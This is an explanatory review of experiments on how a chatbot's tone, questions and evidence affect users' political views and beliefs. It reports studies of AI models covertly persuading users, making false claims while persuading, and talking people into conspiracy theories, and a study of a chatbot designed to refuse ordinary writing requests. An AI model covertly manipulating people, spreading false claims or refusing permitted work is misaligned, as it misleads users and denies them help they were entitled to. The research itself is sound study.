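Listening improved participants' opinion of the canvasser and made them think more about the issue. According to BFHU's *Does Listening Really Change Minds?* (2025), a press statement from a charity that supports the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, it also made them less defensive. These early steps in the proposed mechanism seem to have happened without making the story any more persuasive.

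The two sets of experiments may be compatible. Itzchakov and colleagues measured how far people's attitudes were from the middle, while Santoro and colleagues measured whether views of immigrants became more favourable. If good listening draws people on both sides towards the middle, their movements would partly cancel out in Santoro and colleagues' average. Itzchakov and colleagues' listeners also offered no arguments, so the students had only their own thoughts to consider. A good story may give people enough to think about that listening makes no further difference.

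Santoro and colleagues' experiment is the better guide for a chatbot that argues against a user's view, because the canvassers who told the story were also trying to change minds. Their result suggests that a chatbot shouldn't paraphrase in the hope of winning the argument. It can still paraphrase because users like being understood. Questions are also useful because the user's answer can reveal that the chatbot's objection was mistaken.

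### When disagreement sounds like bad listening

Users may think that a chatbot that disagrees with them has misunderstood them, even when it has understood them perfectly. *Disagreement Gets Mistaken for Bad Listening* (Ren and Schaumberg, 2024) found that speakers rated listeners who disagreed with them as worse listeners than those who agreed, even when both behaved the same way. Speakers tend to believe their own view is correct, so they conclude that anyone who still disagrees can't have been paying attention.

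Students made the opposite mistake in Itzchakov and colleagues' basic income experiment. Compared with students who had a moderate listener, those with a high-quality listener thought they had changed the listener's mind more. They also thought they had changed the listener more than the listener had changed them (4.87 compared with 2.39), although the listeners had only listened. In the vaccination card experiment, the difference between the two kinds of listening was smaller and could be due to chance.

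A chatbot that paraphrases well may therefore lead the user to expect agreement. When it then disagrees, the user may feel misled or decide that it wasn't listening. The wedding user, for example, could reply "You clearly don't get it" even though they had approved the chatbot's summary a minute earlier.

Stating the disagreement early, as Itzchakov and colleagues' listeners did, would avoid raising false hopes. But a chatbot that gives its verdict before asking anything can't take the answers into account. A compromise is to say where it is leaning:

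> I'm inclined to think you should go, but I'd like to understand this better first. Has she done anything like this before?

The user now knows that the question comes from a sceptic and that the answer matters. None of these studies tested such a reply.

Restating may work better when the AI system isn't the one that disagrees. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for Democratic Discourse*, had people who disagreed about gun regulation chat in pairs. In some pairs, a language model suggested rewordings to one person before they sent a message. The suggestions restated what the partner had said, validated the partner's view or made the message more polite, and the writer could ignore them. They improved participants' ratings of the conversations but didn't change views on gun policy. Santoro and colleagues also found that feelings improved but opinions didn't change. However,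 the gun regulation study can't show how much restating contributed by itself.

### Chatbots that ask questions

*Effects of Persuasive Dialogues* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether questions make a chatbot more persuasive. The chatbot, Jessie, asked 790 online workers to donate part of their $2 payment to the charity Save the Children. It opened with personal questions, non-personal questions, both or neither. The personal questions were "Do you have kids?" and "Are you aware of the dangerous situations children face in conflicted areas?" The non-personal ones asked whether people had heard of Save the Children and whether they had donated to a charity before.

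Questions did not increase donations. About 45% of participants donated overall, and the share was slightly higher without questions, though that difference could be due to chance. Personal questions seemed to help only among people who believed Jessie was human. After personal questions, fewer people donated if they saw the label "Jessie (bot)" and correctly believed it than if they saw "Jessie" and believed Jessie was human.

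People's beliefs about whether Jessie was human are weaker evidence than random assignment would provide. The label hardly affected those beliefs. Of those who saw "Jessie (bot)", 36% thought they were talking to a human, compared with 34% of those who saw only "Jessie". People probably judged by how the conversation went, and those whose conversation went well may have been more willing to donate anyway.

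Jessie also asked its questions from fixed templates and then made its appeals in a fixed order, regardless of the answers. One participant took it for a chatbot because it "wouldn't take my answer and kept asking repeatedly". Its question "Are you aware of the dangerous situations" is closer to a leading question than to a request for information. The experiment therefore tested asking questions with little adjustment to the answers, and current language models can fit the next message to the answer far better. Jessie also didn't contradict anything the participants believed.

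Chirpy Cardinal sometimes disagreed with users about harmless subjects such as foods, animals and films. After a user said whether they liked something, the chatbot either agreed, asked for the user's reason and then explained why it disagreed, or disagreed at first and then gave in when the user offered a reason. Chi and colleagues judged these three policies by how often users said yes when the chatbot asked whether they wanted to keep sharing opinions.

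| Policy | Users who wanted to continue | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Always agree | 58.7% | 57.8% to 59.6% |
| Ask for the reason, then disagree | 58.7% | 57.4% to 60.0% |
| Disagree, then give in | 52.7% | 49.2% to 56.2% |

Disagreeing didn't hurt users' view of the chatbot if it asked a question first, and users liked it least when it gave in. That is encouraging for chatbots that keep to an honest opinion. However, Chi and colleagues didn't test a chatbot that disagreed immediately and kept its position, so asking first may not explain the result. Users may have disliked the chatbot for abandoning its opinion after one reply. The disagreement was also about favourite foods, which few people mind much, and users who wanted to continue the conversation hadn't necessarily reconsidered their views. The receptive chatbot in Hruschka and Appel's political experiments asked questions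 too, but its wording also differed from the blunt chatbot's, so those experiments don't isolate the effect of asking.

More recent interviews show how people react to a question when their answer won't change the outcome. In *Beyond Compliance*, Qin, Fan and Zhu (2026) showed 22 creative writers a chatbot, built on GPT-4o, that refused ordinary requests such as continuing a story. The refusals were meant to make writers think about when to rely on AI. In one version, the chatbot first asked what motivated the request, then refused regardless of the reply.

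Writers who usually worked with a fixed focus valued the question because it made them think about why they were turning to AI. Those who wrote more freely rejected it, and one said they might not have "a motivation that I can put into words". Some writers wanted the chatbot to be a caring collaborator and could take a question as a sign of courtesy, while those who wanted a tool preferred it to be direct.

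Qin and colleagues studied refusals, whereas a user who is told that their plan is unfair still gets an answer. But both kinds of user could ask the wedding chatbot for advice. The question "What bothers you most about what she did?" may help one user see that it was the laugh. Another has already explained the situation and wants the chatbot's opinion. The chatbot can serve both by asking a question only when the answer could change its reply, and by giving its opinion straight away if the user asks for it.

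## Live-chat experiments on a chatbot that argues against the user's views

Most of the experiments on paraphrasing and questions used human listeners or chatbots that had little to argue about. Hruschka and Appel's two experiments come closer to a chatbot telling users they are wrong. Participants typed whatever they liked to a language model that argued against one of their strongest political views.

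### Four ways to test a chatbot's style

Suppose researchers want to know how people who plan to skip a sister's wedding respond to a blunt reply and to a gentle one. They could use any of these designs:

| Design | What participants do | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated vignette | Read about someone else's plan and one of the replies, then rate the reply | The effect of exact wording, since everyone in a group reads the same text | Nobody is contradicting the participant |
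| Scripted chat | Pretend to have the plan and follow a mostly fixed conversation | Reactions to a reply addressed to them | The plan is imaginary and the chatbot can't adapt much |
| Side-by-side rating | Compare the two replies | Small differences in how people judge the wording | Real users see only one reply |
| Live chat | Discuss their own quarrel with a chatbot whose system prompt sets its style | Changes in people's own views and feelings | Every conversation is different |

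Park and colleagues presented moral verdicts in vignettes, Cox and colleagues used mostly scripted chats, and Isley and colleagues had people rate rewritten replies side by side. Side-by-side rating needs fewer people because each rater judges both versions, so it doesn't matter if some raters are more generous than others. But these ratings don't measure how either reply would affect someone who read only that one.

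*A practical guide to conversation research* (Yeomans et al., 2023) warns that people are bad at forecasting how they would react in hypothetical situations. It also warns of demand effects, in which participants give the answers they think the researchers want. A live chat avoids the forecasting problem, but demand effects remain if the researchers measure the outcome with a questionnaire.

A live chat may also persuade people more than a single message. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), UK adults changed their political opinions 41% more after a conversation with GPT-4o than after reading a fixed message it had written, and 52% more with GPT-4.5. The fixed messages moved opinions by about 7 percentage points and the conversations by about 10. However, *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (2025) found no significant difference among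 an AI chat, human persuaders paid for success and a fixed text, which all reduced polarization by roughly 10 percentage points.

In live-chat experiments, researchers control the chatbot's instructions but not its replies. In the debates studied in *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people mostly kept their views on controversial issues, while the chatbots often moved towards the user's position. A chatbot told to argue against the user may therefore argue less as the chat goes on, and this decline may be greater in one conversational style than in another.

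### How Hruschka and Appel set up the chats

Hruschka and Appel recruited Americans through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, in January and February 2025. They excluded about 15% of responses under preregistered rules, which left 508 Democrats and Republicans in Experiment 1. Experiment 2 had 527 people, recruited to resemble the US population in age, gender, race and ethnicity.

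Participants first gave their positions on four political issues, including Ukraine. The survey then assigned each person the issue on which their position was most extreme, breaking ties at random. Participants weren't told why they got that issue. They explained their opinion on it in at least three sentences, and this text became the first message of the chat.

The chatbots ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024 that was cheap, quick to reply and good at following instructions. Participants knew that they were talking to an AI and had to send at least six messages. Chance decided which chatbot they got. If a participant wanted to end aid to Ukraine to save money, the replies might have looked like this (the examples are invented):

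| Chatbot | Example |
|---|---|
| Blunt | "That is wrong. Ending aid would not save money, because a Russian victory would force the US to spend far more on defending its allies." |
| Receptive | "I understand why you want that money spent at home, and I agree that waste is a problem. I think ending aid might cost more in the long run, though, because a Russian victory could force the US to spend more on defending its allies." |
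| Questioning | The receptive reply, followed by "What would you most like to see the money spent on?" |
| Control | "Have you ever met a firefighter?" |

The system prompts listed specific kinds of words and phrases to use or avoid, so the model didn't have to work out for itself what counts as receptive. The blunt chatbot had instructions to avoid receptive phrases and use unreceptive ones, so it was less receptive than a chatbot that simply argues.

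The questioning chatbot had the same instructions as the receptive chatbot, plus one to show active listening at the end of every message. Hruschka and Appel count both paraphrases and questions as active listening, but they name only questions as the added component when they discuss the experiments' limitations. We therefore can't tell from the experiments whether paraphrasing helps. In Experiment 2, the researchers left out the receptive chatbot without questions so that the remaining groups could be larger.

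To check the wording, the researchers scored the chats with software based on Yeomans and colleagues' measure. The receptive and questioning chatbots scored far higher than the blunt and control ones (d between 2.43 and 4.07). In Experiment 2, participants also rated the questioning chatbot as a much better listener than the blunt one (d = 3.50). Gaps this large mean that the scores of two groups barely overlap, so if style doesn't affect an outcome, it is unlikely to be because the styles were too similar.

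Neither check measured how strongly the chatbots argued. If the receptive chatbots conceded more, their arguments were weaker than those of the blunt chatbots, so the experiments didn't compare wording alone.

### What the polarization scores measure

Hruschka and Appel's issue polarization score runs from 0 to 5 because it measures distance from the midpoint of an 11-point scale. Before the chat, the average was 4.09 in Experiment 1 and 4.05 in Experiment 2. The average could therefore rise by less than one point, which limits how large an increase in polarization the experiments could detect.

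Participants' views would have moderated somewhat even without any argument. When a survey uses a person's most extreme answer out of four, that answer is often a little more extreme than usual for that person, and the next one tends to be closer to the middle, an effect called regression to the mean. Across all groups, including the control group, scores fell by 0.55 points in Experiment 1 and 0.63 in Experiment 2. The effect of arguing, a d of just under 0.3, is about 0.3 points, which implies that scores in the control group fell by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 points after a chat about firefighters. Comparing against the control group removes this drop, but a simple before-and-after comparison would have made the chatbots look about twice as effective.

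The scale in Hruschka and Appel's experiments can also miss entrenchment, because a participant who started at 5 could become more certain or angrier but couldn't get a higher score. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), which had 336 participants, suggests that people with more extreme views may become entrenched when a chatbot disagrees with them. The average participant in Hruschka and Appel's experiments did become less extreme, so entrenchment can't have been the usual response there.

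The researchers measured affective polarization in two ways. Participants used the 0-to-100 slider, known as a feeling thermometer, to rate someone who disagreed with them about the issue. They also rated how selfish, hypocritical, mean, open-minded, intelligent and empathetic such a person would be.

Many studies instead measure the gap between people's feelings towards their own side and the other side. This gap can shrink because people like their own side less. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, some participants talked with a chatbot that presented itself as a member of their own party but disagreed with them. Their gap shrank by 3.1 points compared with people whose own-party chatbot agreed, and most of this came from a 2.3-point drop in warmth towards their own party. Hruschka and Appel's measures cover only opponents, so a better score means a better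 opinion of the other side.

### The effect on views

With both experiments pooled, arguing made participants' views less extreme by almost the same amount whether the chatbot was blunt (d = 0.28) or questioning (d = 0.27). The four groups did not differ significantly in Experiment 1 alone, so the evidence that arguing worked depends on including Experiment 2. Participants' attitudes towards AI in general did not clearly change the effect.

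The accepted manuscript gives the difference between the two styles as d = -0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.12 to 0.20. The estimate or the interval must be a misprint, since an estimate of this kind should lie in the middle of its interval, which here is 0.04. The estimate should be positive, or the interval should run from -0.20 to 0.12. Either way, the difference is tiny and could easily be due to chance.

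### Warmth, willingness and the choice of baseline

Style had clearer effects on how participants felt and on what they were willing to do next. This table shows the pooled results for the questioning chatbot, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Outcome | Compared with the blunt chatbot (d) | Compared with the firefighter chat (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards opponents (thermometer) | 0.55 (0.39 to 0.71) | 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39) |
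| Opinion of opponents' character | 0.31 (0.15 to 0.47) | 0.31 (0.15 to 0.47) |
| Receptive wording in the participant's own messages | 0.61 (0.45 to 0.78) | 0.49 (0.33 to 0.65) |
| Willingness to talk to the same chatbot again | 1.35 (1.17 to 1.53) | Not reported |
| Willingness to talk to a person who disagrees | 0.29 (0.13 to 0.44) | Not reported |

On the thermometer, the questioning chatbot's advantage over the blunt one was 0.55, more than twice its advantage over the control group's firefighter chat. The blunt chatbot left people about 0.32 below the control group, so more than half of the 0.55 gap came from harm done by bluntness. The researchers warn that unreceptive chatbots could increase polarization.

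Ratings of opponents' character don't show the same harm. They were 0.31 more favourable with the questioning chatbot than with either the blunt one or the control, which suggests that the blunt chatbot had little effect on them. Perhaps an unpleasant argument makes people feel colder towards opponents in general without convincing them that opponents are selfish or stupid.

The importance of the baseline is even clearer in the results for the receptive chatbot that didn't ask questions. In Experiment 1, it beat the blunt chatbot by 0.55 on the thermometer but did no better than the control (d = -0.01, -0.25 to 0.24). On opponents' character, it beat the blunt chatbot by 0.33, but its 0.21 advantage over the control could be due to chance (-0.03 to 0.46).

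The questioning and receptive chatbots could be equally effective. The receptive chatbot's interval on the thermometer reaches 0.24, slightly above the questioning chatbot's pooled result of 0.23. So although the questioning chatbot beat the control, this doesn't establish that the questions made the difference.

Hruschka and Appel's only preregistered comparison for willingness to talk again was with the blunt chatbot. The largest effect in the experiments, 1.35, may therefore mostly reflect how much people disliked the blunt chatbot. The same is true of willingness to talk to a human opponent, which could have risen after the questioning chatbot or fallen after the blunt one.

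The experiments also didn't include a chatbot told to argue but given no instructions about style, which would be the most useful baseline for a developer. Most current chatbots are polite by default. If a chatbot like that is already fairly receptive, making it more receptive would probably help less than the comparisons with the blunt chatbot suggest.

### Intellectual humility

Participants became more intellectually humble after talking to the questioning chatbot. Pooling both experiments, Hruschka and Appel report a d of 0.26 (0.10 to 0.42), though they don't specify the comparison group. Experiment 2 is easier to interpret because participants rated their humility on the 7-point scale before and after the chat. In the researchers' model, the change in the questioning-chatbot group was 0.14 points above the three-group average, and the change in the blunt-chatbot group was 0.11 below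 it. The control group's change was therefore about 0.03 below average. Most of the 0.25-point difference between the two styles came from the increase with the questioning chatbot.

The researchers propose that humility in turn makes views less extreme. People whose humility increased more also tended to moderate their views more. A statistical analysis of Experiment 2 found that the questioning chatbot had a statistically significant indirect effect through humility, but this effect made views less extreme by only about 0.04 points on the 0-to-5 scale. Participants also reported their humility and their views in the same questionnaire, so those who had just moderated their position may have described themselves as more open as a result.

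People who were humbler before the chat moderated their views slightly more overall. But humility made no clear difference to how much the arguing chatbots moved people compared with the firefighter chat. This is a little surprising, since openness to new information seems like it would make people easier to persuade.

### Users echo the chatbot

*Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict* left open whether people would echo receptive wording from a machine. Hruschka and Appel's participants did, writing more receptive messages to the questioning chatbot than to the blunt one (d = 0.61) or in the firefighter chat (d = 0.49). The receptive chatbot without questions had similar effects in Experiment 1 (d = 0.67 and 0.61), so people don't seem to need questions to respond receptively.

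The comparison with the blunt chatbot is fairer, because people have little reason to write "I see your point" in a chat about firefighters. Even in that comparison, more receptive wording doesn't show that participants took in the chatbot's argument.

The habit didn't carry over when participants in Experiment 2 then replied to another person's opinion on a different topic. Their wording was about equally receptive in all groups. Participants were more willing to talk to a human opponent after the questioning chatbot than after the blunt one, but there is no sign that they would have handled the conversation any better.

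### How small a difference the experiments could detect

An experiment can miss a real difference because its groups are too small. A common formula gives the number of people needed in each of two groups:

> n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d², or about 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual rule that chance alone should produce a significant result only 5% of the time. The 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size d. The 2 is there because both groups' averages are uncertain.

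| True difference (d) | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 52 |
| 0.30 | 175 |
| 0.23 | 297 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 |

If the groups were equal in size, Hruschka and Appel had about 127 people per chatbot in Experiment 1 and 176 in Experiment 2. Chatbots that appeared in both experiments had about 300 people each, enough to reliably detect an effect of about d = 0.23 or larger. The receptive chatbot without questions was tested only in Experiment 1, which had enough people to reliably detect an effect of about d = 0.35 or larger.

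The effects on warmth and willingness are large enough to detect with groups of this size. Detecting a true difference of 0.04 between the styles' effects on views would take nearly 10,000 people per group, so the result doesn't show that style has no effect on views. The confidence interval makes a difference of more than about 0.20 unlikely, but 0.20 would still be about 70% of the effect of arguing at all.

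A design that varies several features independently makes better use of its participants. In *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, each person received one counterargument from a language model. Four features were randomised independently: whether it was respectful, whether it used evidence, whether it signalled willingness to compromise, and which party its supposed writer belonged to. About half of the 3,230 people therefore saw a respectful version and half a disrespectful one, which is enough to detect an effect of about d = 0.10. Tone had no clear effect on people's positions or their certainty. This is stronger evidence that style matters little for views, although a single counterargument is less exposure than a conversation.

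The same approach could separate the effects of the features that Hruschka and Appel combined. Their questioning chatbot differed from the blunt one in its hedges, acknowledgements, negations and questions. Researchers could instead build four chatbots, with blunt or receptive wording and with or without questions. With 1,200 people, 600 would see each kind of wording and 600 would get questions, so the experiment could reliably detect an average effect of about 0.16 for either feature.

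Questions may also work better when they prompt users to make arguments. *Beyond argumentation*, a working paper on two experiments with 5,000 people, tested a "Socratic" AI system that prompted people to articulate supporting arguments. This moderated extreme positions on gun regulation related to mental health more than reflective writing did. Hruschka and Appel's chatbot gave its own counterarguments first, and users may have treated the questions that followed as a courtesy.

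### Newer models and similar experiments

Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments exactly. The publication list in Hruschka's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) had no follow-up as of May. The closest test on a newer model is *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026), which used OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In its preregistered experiment, 469 Americans debated a political issue with a chatbot, and another 58 wrote an essay instead.

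Some participants had to defend their own view while the chatbot argued against it, as in Hruschka and Appel's experiments. An adversarial version of the chatbot opened with phrases like "No offense, but..." and kept trying to win the argument. A collaborative version used phrases like "Help me see what I'm missing..." and looked for common ground without necessarily conceding.

The chatbot's style made no significant difference to these participants' feelings. The gap between their opinions of people who agreed with them and people who disagreed shrank by 0.27 standard deviations after the collaborative chat and by 0.34 after the adversarial one. Zhu and colleagues had predicted that the adversarial chatbot would do worse.

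This conflicts with the earlier result on warmth, but less than it seems to. With only about 117 people per style, the experiment had roughly a two-in-three chance of detecting a true difference of 0.31. The adversarial chatbot was also probably milder than the earlier blunt one, since both versions ended by commenting on the merits of the participant's arguments. If much of the earlier difference arose because bluntness did harm, a milder chatbot would produce a smaller difference.

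The other participants had to argue against their own view, so the chatbot defended what they really believed. In this group, the collaborative style did reduce the gap more than the adversarial one (d = 0.26). People who are already doing something uncomfortable may benefit more from a friendly partner, but a user whom a chatbot contradicts is not in that position.

Zhu and colleagues' results on how views changed agree better with Hruschka and Appel's. Participants who defended their view against the chatbot moved further towards the other side than those who defended it in an essay (d = 0.43), though the essay group was small. Hearing the opposing arguments seems to have mattered with both an old, small model and a much newer one.

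In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, by contrast, talking with a disagreeing chatbot did not change people's positions. The experiment used GPT-4.1 and had 1,983 participants, but it was designed to test expectations about parties rather than persuasion. Chats lasted at most four exchanges, and the comparison group also talked about politics, with a chatbot that agreed with them.

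One of its results does bear on style. People who talked with a chatbot from the other party that disagreed with them felt 2.3 points warmer towards that party than people who talked with a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them. The researchers suggest this could be because the chatbot had instructions to stay civil. They treat the result cautiously, because the related drop in affective polarization disappeared when they looked only at people who correctly identified the chatbot's position.

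### After the chat ends

Hruschka and Appel measured everything right after the chat, when a pleasant or irritating conversation is still fresh. Warmer feelings seem to fade quickly. When Zhu and colleagues' participants came back two weeks later, the gap between their opinions of the two sides had widened again. But they were answering about a new issue, so they may still have felt warmer towards opponents on the old one. The gains in warmth in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* were also no longer detectable after four weeks or more.

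Changes in views may last longer. In the first experiment of *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, a chatbot reduced polarization by 20 percentage points, and the effects persisted for a month. If this pattern holds generally, the part of Hruschka and Appel's results that depends on style would disappear sooner than the part that doesn't. Nobody has tested this by measuring both outcomes in the same people some time after chats in different styles.

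Survey participants also have to talk about politics to get paid, while ordinary users can change the subject. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment with a chatbot that argued against users' views on universal basic income whenever the conversation allowed. Over eight weeks, attitudes moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, about an eighth of the effect of one chat in Hruschka and Appel's experiments. The researchers note that many people avoid political content when they can, and that those who bring up politics are probably the hardest to persuade.

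The users in that experiment didn't know that the chatbot had instructions to persuade them, and they hadn't asked for its opinion. A user who asks whether it's fair to skip a wedding has chosen the subject and wants an answer, so the chatbot has a chance to disagree. That user can also close the chat after one blunt reply, which Hruschka and Appel's participants couldn't do without leaving the survey. Willingness to continue may matter more in ordinary use than in these experiments, because a user who leaves never reads the rest of the argument.

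## Tone, arguments and the AI label as causes of changed views

Suppose a user who was sure that antibiotics cure colds gives up that belief after talking to a chatbot. The change could have come from the chatbot's courtesy, its explanation that colds come from viruses, or the user's knowledge that it was an AI system. In Hruschka and Appel's experiments, arguing with a chatbot made people's political views less extreme by about the same amount whether the chatbot was blunt or receptive, so its style can't have been the main cause of that change.

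Tone could affect whether users change their views because people who feel attacked tend to defend themselves instead of listening. Evidence could also matter, since users may never have heard a good reason to doubt what they believe. People may also accept a correction more easily from a machine, which has no pride at stake and won't think less of them. To separate these explanations, researchers vary one factor and keep the others as constant as they can.

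### Debunking with and without evidence

Much of this research is about conspiracy theories, because many psychologists thought that evidence could hardly shift them. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that evidence could weaken these beliefs. Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024) describes their study, in which 2,190 Americans chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Those in the debunking group spent three rounds discussing a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months.

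The chatbot was very polite, which might have explained the result. One participant believed aliens had visited a shopping mall in Miami. The chatbot's first reply began, "I appreciate your perspective, and it does sound like quite an event!" It then explained why so many police might have turned up and how a video can mislead. The participant's belief fell from 78 to 12 out of 100.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2025), in *Just the facts*, tried to find out which part of such conversations does the work. They tested eight versions of the debunking chat with GPT-4 on 1,297 people. The researchers varied the conversation in ways such as these:

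- They told participants that the AI aimed to change their minds.
- They asked participants to debate the AI.
- GPT-4 gave facts without otherwise trying to persuade.
- GPT-4 kept its explanations short.
- GPT-4 tried to persuade without giving any counterevidence.

Only the version without counterevidence failed to reduce belief. In *MIT study*, Walsh describes a version that presented evidence without "cordial chitchat and rapport-building", probably the one that only gave facts. Rand told Nieman Lab that this version worked just as well as the friendly one.

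GPT-4 did not succeed in changing conspiracy beliefs without facts, even when instructed to persuade. A sympathetic chatbot might have done so if people held these beliefs mainly to meet a psychological need. However, showing that a chatbot works equally well without rapport is harder than showing that it still works. With about 160 people per version, the experiment could reliably detect a difference between two versions of about d = 0.3, or somewhat less if the analysis adjusted for starting beliefs, so it could have missed a modest benefit of rapport.

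Costello, Pennycook and Rand also analysed the tactics that GPT-4 used. Only the tactics based on reasoning helped explain the change in belief. Participants who felt persuaded mostly credited the AI's rational, evidence-focused approach, though people may prefer to think that reasons persuaded them. Belief fell more among people who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to look for evidence against one's own view.

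Facts may work better when they address the person's own reasons. *Just the facts* attributes the effect to targeted counterarguments. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* studied 789 US adults in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. Some Democrats thought the attempt was fake, and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. People who discussed their theory with a language model believed it less afterwards than people who chatted with one about something else or read a fact sheet (d = 0.38). That figure seems to combine the two comparison groups, so the advantage over the fact sheet alone may be smaller.

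### Information compared with other strategies

Political opinions depend on values as well as facts, but information seems to be persuasive there too. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 76,977 UK adults took part in experiments with 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight instructions. The basic one was simply to be as persuasive as possible. The others were to:

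- present facts and evidence
- tell stories
- appeal to the user's moral values
- point out that other people agree
- argue in the style of a parliamentary debate
- draw out the user's views before arguing, a method called deep canvassing
- choose freely among these strategies

Models instructed to use facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. The next-best strategy beat the basic instruction by only 1.4 points. Moral appeals and deep canvassing, in which the chatbot listens to the user first, did worse than the basic instruction. Deep canvassing may have done worse partly because the conversations lasted only about seven turns, so a chatbot that used some of them to discuss the user's views had fewer left for arguments.

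The number of factual claims seems to explain much of the difference between strategies. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when instructed to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. However, the researchers randomly assigned the instructions, not the number of claims, and an instruction to use facts could also make a model sound more confident or less personal. *Just the facts* tested the effect of evidence more directly by removing it.

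A model can persuade people even when some of its claims are false. When the researchers told the same version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The false claims themselves didn't seem to make it more persuasive. When the researchers told another model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make information up, it made more false claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive. The likelier explanation is that a model that produces many claims quickly also gets more of them wrong.

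*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment in which 2,724 Americans each talked to a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The model could also talk people into such theories. Users respond to what looks like good evidence, and they often can't check it during a chat, so a changed mind is a poor sign that the chatbot was right.

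*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* also predicted that AI systems might become more persuasive than the best human persuaders, because they can produce large amounts of information almost instantly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested AI against ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive, as predicted, but this result alone doesn't show that its supply of facts was the reason, because a language model differs from a champion debater in other ways too.

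Evidence doesn't always change views, though. Storyboard18's *AI boosts online political discourse quality, study finds, but caveats remain* (2025) reports that the single counterarguments in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* did not alter core political beliefs. In a longer conversation, a chatbot can answer the user's next objection.

### Computers as social actors

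The AI label could make people more or less receptive to disagreement, depending on how they treat machines. In 1994, Clifford Nass and colleagues proposed that people automatically apply the social rules they use with each other to computers, even though they know computers have no feelings. This theory, called "computers are social actors", implies that a condescending chatbot should annoy people much as a condescending person would, and that a correction should work about equally well from either.

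*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* gives two reasons, besides the lower risk of embarrassment, to expect that an AI label would help. People may react to a chatbot socially but less strongly than to a person, so they feel less pressure and argue back less. They may also use the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut of assuming that something is objective because it is a machine.

The AI label could also make people less receptive, because those who have seen chatbots make things up, or who distrust the companies that build them, may discount a correction they would have accepted from a doctor.

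### Opposing messages from an AI source

Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025), in *Receptive to AI*, found evidence that an AI label makes people more receptive to opposing views. In each of four preregistered experiments, all participants read the same message opposing their own view, but some believed it came from an AI system and others believed it came from people. The published version reports 2,061 participants. The figures below come from an earlier conference version, which reports 2,116.

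The first two experiments used a message about universal healthcare. One compared ChatGPT with another study participant as the supposed source, and the other compared it with an expert:

| Average rating of the source | ChatGPT | Another participant | ChatGPT | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 4.14 | 4.64 | 4.21 | 5.06 |
| Informativeness | 6.16 | 5.30 | 6.35 | 5.82 |
| Intent to persuade | 5.17 | 5.59 | 5.26 | 6.54 |

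Participants rated ChatGPT as less biased, more informative and less intent on persuading them than either the expert or the fellow participant. ChatGPT's ratings barely differed between the two experiments, but participants rated the expert as more biased and much more intent on persuading them than the fellow participant. The size of ChatGPT's advantage therefore depends on which human it is compared with.

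This makes the other two experiments harder to interpret. In one, participants were more open to a message about vaccination, and more willing to share such information and look for more of it, when they thought the message came from Bard, an early Google chatbot, rather than a social media influencer. In the other, a message about gun control was attributed to either PaLM 2, a Google language model, or an advocacy group. Participants felt warmer towards people on the other side when the message had the AI label (40.5 compared with 36.0 on a feeling thermometer). But influencers and advocacy groups try to persuade people as part of their work, so participants may have been reacting to that rather than to whether the source was human or machine.

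The participants also read a message instead of having a conversation. Lu and colleagues mainly found greater openness, and they describe their evidence of changed attitudes as preliminary. In *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025), Tormala warns that the experiments did not consider whether the messages were accurate. In the vaccination experiment, for instance, supporters of vaccines read a case against them. If an AI label makes people more open to opposing messages, it can also make them more open to inaccurate ones.

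### An AI system or a human expert

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested the effect of the AI label in live conversations. Their 955 participants described either a conspiracy theory they believed or another belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. They rated their confidence in the belief from 0 to 100, discussed it for two rounds and rated it again. GPT-4o wrote every reply and argued with facts and evidence.

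The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert", without saying whether the expert was human. They also instructed GPT-4o to write neutrally in half of the conditions and to sound like a person chatting in the other half.

Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and confidence in the other beliefs fell by about 5. Neither the label nor the human-like style made a significant difference, alone or in combination. The researchers calculated that the data favoured a statistical model without label and style by about 518,000 to 1. This is less decisive than it sounds, because the fuller model had six extra terms and the calculation penalizes each of them. Spread equally across those terms, the odds are about 9 to 1 for each, which is still good evidence against a large effect.

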